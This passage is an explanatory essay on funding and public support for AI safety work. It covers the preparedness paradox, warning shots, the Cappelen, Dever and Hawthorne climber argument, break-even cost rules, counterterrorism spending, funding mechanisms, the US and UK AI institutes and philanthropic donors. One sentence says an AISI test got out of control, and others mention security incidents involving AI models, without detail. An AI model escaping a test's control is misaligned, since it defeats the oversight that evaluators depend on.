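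A related charge is that companies talk about catastrophe to sell their products, because a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. In 2023 Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep-learning research team, accused large companies of spreading fear of extinction to win rules that would burden smaller rivals.

One reply is that some warnings came before the products. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Another reply is that many people who give these warnings have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

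These replies show that marketing departments didn't simply invent the fear. Companies may still exaggerate, because an executive can sincerely believe a warning and also notice that it impresses investors. A company's motive doesn't determine whether its warning is true, so the sensible thing is to check the evidence. But the public does seem to care about motives, so independent researchers and government testers may be better messengers than executives.

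### What the public doesn't hear

Some writers on AI safety regard the preparedness paradox as mainly a failure of communication, in which the public loses track of two facts.

Because of *hindsight bias*, people tend to assume that the authorities knew before a danger arrived what everyone knows now, so an honest mistake looks like stupidity or deceit. In early 2020, for example, American health officials told the public not to wear masks, then reversed that advice in April. If they had said clearly at first how little they knew, they might have lost less trust.

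Another message describes what people did to prevent the harm. The argument for it is that fewer people would have dismissed Y2K if the repairs had received as much coverage as the fears. In the Katrina experiment, a few sentences about the benefits of preparation changed people's choices, which gives this argument some support.

Y2K fits the argument less well, because most Americans credited the repairs at first and opinion turned only later. People also need to know whether the work made a difference, since someone may know that programmers spent years on Y2K and still think the effort was wasted.

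Institutions usually earn trust by handling many small emergencies well. There may not be much time for that with AI, which is one reason some people think individuals will have to make the case for safety work instead. Individuals can sound more sincere than a company, but opponents can discredit a whole argument by attacking the person who makes it.

Others in AI safety worry that even a real failure might not get the public's attention. People now get their news from such different sources that some groups may dismiss a disaster as a hoax. New models also come out so often that few are obvious turning points, as ChatGPT's release was in 2022. And because people's fears about AI range from lost jobs to extinction, they may be watching for different failures.

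National polls changed little after the Hugging Face break-in, which fits this account but may only mean that few people heard about it. A wide range of fears may even help, since people who don't worry about catastrophe can still support safety rules because of other fears, as happened in the July focus groups.

A failure that gets attention may not lead to caution. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, alarmed Americans demanded faster progress. Within a year Congress had passed a large education act to train more scientists, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. A frightening AI attack could similarly persuade a government to build more powerful systems of its own before a rival does.

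### When alarm pays

If budgets rise after failures and shrink after quiet years, people who work on safety have a financial reason to keep others worried. They can overstate a danger before it arrives, or overstate what they prevented afterwards. For example, some suppliers who profited from Y2K repairs exaggerated the threat. Safety workers may also believe their own exaggerations, because people who think a danger is small tend to choose other jobs.

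Suspicion of this kind can hurt honest people too. Hartmann describes a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) in which voters can't tell whether prevention is necessary, and corrupt politicians can profit from paying for it. Suppose that 30% of mayors are corrupt and always order a levee so that they can take a cut. The honest ones order a levee only if the town needs it, which is half the time. When a mayor orders one, the chance that the mayor is corrupt is:

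0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%

Ordering the levee has made the mayor look worse, even if the town needs it. People are less suspicious of flood relief, because everybody can see the flooded houses.

In Malawi, Hartmann found no sign that suspicion of corruption explained why villagers gave candidates so little credit for preparation. But villagers were told whether each candidate had a record of corruption, so they had less to be suspicious about than voters in a real election.

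One remedy in this model is for an engineer whom everyone trusts to confirm that the town needs a levee. Every mayor would then order one, honest or corrupt, so people couldn't infer anything about the mayor from the order, and the chance of corruption would stay at 30%. This is an argument for having the danger from AI assessed by people whose income doesn't depend on the answer.

Research on false alarms weakens a common reply to the worry about incentives, which is that safety workers who want a long career will be honest because exaggeration destroys credibility. If hundreds of false tornado warnings reduce trust in forecasters only a little, the penalty for exaggerating may be too small to stop anybody. People can also check a tornado warning within hours, while someone who overstates a long-term risk may retire before anyone can check the claim.

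Scoring forecasts can reward honesty when results arrive quickly. The *Brier score*, for example, penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. If an attack really has a 10% chance of succeeding, a forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, while an exaggerated forecast of 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25. This would work for predictions about the next round of safety tests, but nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to use the result.

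AI companies have much more money at stake than safety researchers do, and they often benefit from reassuring people. That is a good reason to distrust their reassurances too, but it doesn't make exaggerated warnings more accurate.

### Can safeguards make the first failure worse?

If people act mainly after failures, preventing small failures removes the warnings that might have stopped a large one. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a related argument that doesn't depend on public opinion. In their example, a rock climber is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls from a height that kills her instead of one that breaks her ankle.

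Their argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a serious safety failure, defined as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen at some point. The second is that the more powerful AI is at the first such failure, the worse we should expect things to be. The third is that safeguards delay that failure until AI is more powerful, and the fourth is that we shouldn't do things we expect to make the world worse. Together, these premises imply that we shouldn't add the safeguards. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle and expect many readers to look for a premise to reject.

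The most obvious candidate for a message that costs credibility is the claim that failure is certain. Suppose that without a safeguard, a disaster will kill 10,000 people. With it, there is a 40% chance that no disaster ever happens and a 60% chance of a later one that kills 15,000. Expected deaths fall to 9,000, so the safeguard is worth having. But if the later disaster would kill 100,000, expected deaths rise to 60,000, and the safeguard would need a better than 90% chance of preventing disaster for good to be worth having.

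Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up with the danger. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people somewhere, and that near-perfect safety requires a precision that causing damage does not. Even if safety and danger grow equally fast, the balance between them will fluctuate, and one bad moment with a very powerful system could be disastrous. These are reasonable concerns, but the paper supports them with analogies instead of measurements, so we can't use them to judge whether a particular safeguard is keeping up.

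Another reply is to limit the damage from a failure as well as the chance of one. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab one as she fell. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such measures can be worthwhile. Their argument has little force against a limit on how powerful AI systems may become, since that would be like limiting how high the climber can go. They mention restrictions on research and hardware as possible consequences.

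It may also be a mistake to look only at the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it is plainly right, even though the first attack to succeed will then be a bigger one. They agree, but point out that the case changes if the village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself.

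That is the argument for letting warning shots happen. Leaving the city aside, losing the village would reduce the expected number of deaths only if it raised the town's chance of survival by more than 2,000 ÷ 30,000, or about seven percentage points. Nobody could be confident of that, because people respond so unevenly to disasters, and most people would think it wrong to sacrifice the village anyway.

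It would be much better to prevent a disaster and tell the public about the danger. For AI, reports of near misses and published safety tests can reveal a danger before it kills anyone. The hurricane experiments suggest that a near-miss report should explain how close the disaster came to happening, or the public may conclude that the people responsible for safety have everything under control.

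## When should funding continue, and what makes it last?

People who believe a safety programme prevented harm may still be right to cut it, because it should continue only if the harm it is likely to prevent in future is worth more than it costs. For rare disasters, a decade without one is almost no evidence of whether the programme meets that test. Laws, fees and insurance rules have kept several safety programmes going through decades without a disaster, but they give less protection against a government that dislikes the work. Politics has also caused most of the problems at the American AI testing centre, while Britain's has just received a large funding increase.

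### When a cut is right

Some safety work finishes. The American Y2K council could close in March 2000 because a computer program that stores four-digit years doesn't need the same repair again. (Programs repaired by windowing will need another one eventually, so somebody should at least have kept a list of them.)

Other work has to continue because the danger is still there. A levee weakens without maintenance, and the screwworm barrier needed new sterile flies every week. Current safety is a poor guide to whether work can stop, because things may look as safe behind a well-kept levee as they do after a finished repair. A better test is what would happen over the next ten years if the work stopped.

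The hazard from AI is growing, so a testing budget that was generous in 2023 may be too small for the models of 2026, even if nothing has gone wrong. But spending doesn't have to grow as fast as the danger, because the work can get cheaper, as Y2K repairs did once programmers had written tools for them.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a programme costs *C* a year. Without it, a disaster that would cost *L* has a yearly chance *p*, and the programme removes a share *r* of that chance. On average it saves *p* × *r* × *L* a year, so it pays for itself if:

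*p* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*)

For example, a programme might cost $50 million a year and halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster. It breaks even when the yearly chance of the disaster without the programme is $50 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion), or 0.1%.

By the 3/*n* rule for quiet records, it would take about 3,000 quiet years to show that the annual chance was below 0.1%, so a quiet decade is not enough reason to cut this programme.

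The answer depends heavily on *r*, which is often the hardest number to estimate:

| Share of the chance removed (*r*) | Break-even chance per year | Equivalent to one disaster every |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.056% | 1,800 years |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 10% | 0.5% | 200 years |
| 1% | 5% | 20 years |

If *r* is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, the right value is the average, 50%, because the savings are proportional to *r*. Averaging the two break-even chances instead gives 0.28%, nearly three times the correct figure.

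This shortcut fails if the programme works worst when the danger is greatest, which is plausible for AI. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, AI is fairly easy to control, so the yearly chance of disaster is 0.02% and testing removes 90% of it. In the second, AI is hard to control, so the chance is 0.2% and testing removes only 10%. Multiplying the average chance (0.11%) by the average *r* (50%) gives an estimated saving of $55 million a year, slightly more than the programme costs. But the programme saves $18 million a year in the first case and $20 million in the second, so the true average is $19 million, which is less than it costs.

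The rule is also less useful for extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $7 million, a typical American figure, the same $50 million programme breaks even at a yearly chance of about one in 560 million, so nearly any programme that reduces the risk at all would pass. Funders would learn more by comparing programmes, since the money can only be spent once.

### Counterterrorism after 9/11

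The break-even rule can justify spending less. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied it to the increase in American domestic counterterrorism spending after 2001. They estimated the increase at $75 billion a year, including homeland security, intelligence, and state and local spending.

Mueller and Stewart assumed that older measures and a more watchful public already removed 45% of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 50%. On those assumptions, the new spending broke even only if terrorists would otherwise have done $150 billion of damage a year. That equals 300 attacks the size of the Boston Marathon bombing every year, or three the size of 9/11 every four years.

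They found nothing close to that. In the twelve years after 9/11, 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks inside the United States came to light, and the attackers killed 19 people. Many plots were small, and the most ambitious plotters were mostly incapable of carrying out their plans.

One objection is that this record was quiet because of the spending. Mueller and Stewart reply that there were also few plots in the months just after 9/11, before the new security was in place. This is a good reply because those months come closest to showing the country without the safeguard, though they were few and the public was unusually watchful. Officials also told the reporter Dana Priest that they had stopped plots they couldn't discuss. When she asked for any details she could print, even in general terms, they gave her none.

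Their conclusion is weaker for the worst attacks. They cite an estimate that a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station would cost $5 trillion. At that cost, the spending would break even if it halved a 3% yearly chance of such an attack. Mueller and Stewart think the real chance is very small, but twelve years without a nuclear attack is not enough evidence to establish that it is below 3%.

Some programmes looked worth the money under the same method. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that work removed 90% of the risk, it would break even as long as an attack like 9/11 would otherwise happen once every 60 years. If it removed only 50%, the attacks would have to happen once every 33 years. Hardened cockpit doors also looked worth the money. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's work, but Mueller and Stewart judged that they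 added almost nothing to the other measures.

Homeland security spending nevertheless fell only slightly during these fairly quiet years. In a Cato Institute paper, Mueller and Stewart suggest this is because officials are too afraid of the reaction if they relax a security measure, even one that isn't worth its cost. A budget's survival is therefore poor evidence that it is the right size.

### Arrangements that depend less on attention

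Most safety programmes have to ask for money every year. Six arrangements can make their funding depend less on whether people are thinking about the danger.

A *legal mandate* requires somebody to do the work. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, California required hospitals to replace or strengthen buildings that might collapse. The law still applies, although no comparable earthquake has hit a large Californian city since. The share of hospital buildings in the most dangerous class fell from about 40% in 2001 to less than 10% by the early 2020s. But the state has repeatedly postponed the deadlines, the first of which was 2008, because hospitals had to pay for the work themselves. RAND, a research organisation, estimated in 2019 that meeting the final standard would cost between $34 billion and $143 billion. Mandates are hard to abolish, but governments can easily delay them, and they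 are hard to adjust if someone finds a cheaper way to save lives.

*Fees on the regulated industry* replace taxpayers' money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, has recovered most of its budget this way since a 1990 law. It has kept inspecting reactors through more than four decades without another accident as serious as Three Mile Island. Its staff still fell from nearly 4,000 in 2010 to fewer than 3,000 in the early 2020s, partly because old reactors closed and companies built few new ones.

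Companies that pay fees to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also want a say in them, and in 2019 Congress limited what the NRC could charge per reactor. Fees also didn't protect the NRC's independence from the White House. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners without giving a cause.

*Multi-year funds* set money aside in advance. In 2004, after the anthrax letters, Congress gave Project BioShield $5.6 billion to spend over ten years on medicines and vaccines against biological and other attacks. The fund was meant to assure drug companies that the government would still be buying when their products were ready. When the ten years ended, Congress provided $255 million for 2014, less than half the original yearly average. The fund had delayed the decline, but it hadn't stopped later Congresses from moving at least a quarter of the money to other purposes.

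A fund can also grow automatically. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, FEMA spent only 10% of its risk-reduction money before disasters. A 2018 law was meant to change this by letting FEMA set aside up to 6% of its expected disaster spending for prevention, so that prevention funding would rise with disaster spending. FEMA cancelled the resulting grant programme in April 2025, calling it wasteful and political. States sued, and in December a federal judge ruled that the cancellation was illegal. The formula didn't prevent the cancellation, but it gave the states legal grounds to challenge it.

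An *endowment*, a sum invested so that its income pays for the work, is the most independent form of funding because no legislature has to renew it. But it can also keep paying for work that is no longer useful, since outsiders can't easily stop the payments.

*Insurance requirements* give private insurers a reason to care about safety, because they would have to pay after an accident. Since 1957 American reactor operators have had to buy as much cover as insurers would sell, and the insurers inspect the plants. The cover was $60 million at first and is now $500 million per site. If an accident cost more than that, all the operators would share the cost, up to about $16 billion. Congress has renewed the scheme several times, most recently in 2024 for 40 years.

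The drawback of this arrangement was a limit on what operators can owe. The Fukushima accident cost Japan roughly ten times what American operators would together have to pay, so neither they nor their insurers have a financial reason to prevent the other nine-tenths of such a loss. Insurers had little experience with nuclear accidents in 1957 and have little with AI disasters now, so a similar requirement for AI might start with low limits. Premiums can also fall after years without accidents, as budgets do.

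*Mandatory audits* put the cost on the companies being checked. After the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies, and funded it with a fee on public companies and brokers. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board, but that provision broke the Senate's rules for such bills, so the board survived.

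Audits are especially prone to capture because companies usually choose and pay their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements found that 59% did. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

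Illinois will be the first American state to require audits of AI developers. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The audits won't need a vote on funding each year, so they should survive quiet periods better than a government testing budget, though nobody knows yet whether they will be any good.

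The Gujarat result suggests that this depends on who picks and pays the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. The British and American governments also test models, so this is slightly overstated, but the companies decide whether to let them. The federation proposes an independent body to accredit and fund assessors, much like the central fund in Gujarat.

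### The American and British AI institutes

The American and British governments both set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and neither institute still has that name.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Name since 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), changed again in 2026 | AI Security Institute (AISI) |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | About $80 million, before an increase in October 2026 |
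| Legal basis | Executive decision, with a bill in Congress | Government decision, without an act of Parliament |
| Power over companies | None | None |

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers could change the institute's job without Parliament's approval because no act of Parliament defined it.

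That June, the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The centre still kept testing models. In September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

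CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress told NIST, the centre's parent agency, to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research but only "up to" $10 million of it through CAISI. A government technology fund also lent it $10 million over two years. That brings its funding to about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

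A flat budget is a small cut after inflation, and a larger one relative to the number and power of the models that need testing. But in 2026 CAISI lost more in leadership and influence than in funding. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. By November the centre still had no permanent director, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people quoted in the article feared that the centre's findings would be softened to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more money.

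Congress was still interested in the federal AI security centre in June, when the House science committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. The law would make the centre harder to abolish but wouldn't guarantee its budget, because Congress would still have to provide the authorised money each year in a separate bill.

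Members of both parties also objected to the secrecy. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) that publication would help America stay ahead in AI. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department why it had lost two directors and blocked reports, and was particularly worried about propaganda in Chinese models. He also quotes an assessment of a Chinese model that the centre published with AISI in July, so it hadn't stopped publishing entirely.

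Supporters of CAISI often present it as a way to help the United States compete. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations asked the House to increase CAISI's funding. In their letter, they wrote much more about innovation and American leadership than about protecting the public. This is sensible lobbying, because a programme with two purposes can survive when people lose interest in one of them. But it could also change the work, because an office that has promised to help American companies win may find it awkward to report that one of their models is dangerous.

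More money might achieve little if nobody has to act on CAISI's findings. CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the Commerce Department blocked them, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. The companies' safety reports on those models and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 listed several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI's *r* in the break-even rule may be low as much because it lacks authority as because it lacks money.

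By contrast, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, without saying over what period. If AISI spends it all in one year, its budget will roughly triple, but spread over four years, the money would raise its annual budget by about half. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to concern about recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. That fits the rising part of the prevention cycle, so it doesn't show what Britain would do after a few calm years. AISI got the increase even though one of its own tests had got out of control that summer.

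The United States will soon make its next funding decision. According to MeriTalk, the White House has proposed cutting NIST's budget for fiscal 2027 and taking $707 million from the federal cybersecurity agency, which it accused of caring more about censorship than about protecting important systems. Congress rejected a similar request the year before and gave NIST $492 million more than the White House wanted. Temporary funding runs out on December 11, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the final amounts as unsettled.

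### Philanthropic money

Private donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety, and they don't need voters to agree with them. The largest has been Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It had given the field more than $300 million by 2023, and in early 2025 it offered another $40 million for technical research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave away about $34 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI.

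The most sudden loss of private money came from a funder's bankruptcy and had nothing to do with how dangerous AI seemed. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes by September 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, misused customers' money. The fund's staff resigned, and lawyers for the bankrupt company later tried to recover some of the grants. In 2024, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation stopped supporting several smaller areas, including research on whether AI systems could have minds, as it concentrated on fewer causes.

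The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, is better protected because in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens then worth about $665 million. It can keep working through many years without an AI disaster, whatever politicians or other donors think.

Much of the rest depends on how well AI companies do. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, whose founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large share of OpenAI, promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. If these companies lose most of their value, safety funding could fall sharply while the models remain just as dangerous. If they prosper, researchers may have plenty of money but find it harder to criticise the companies it came from.
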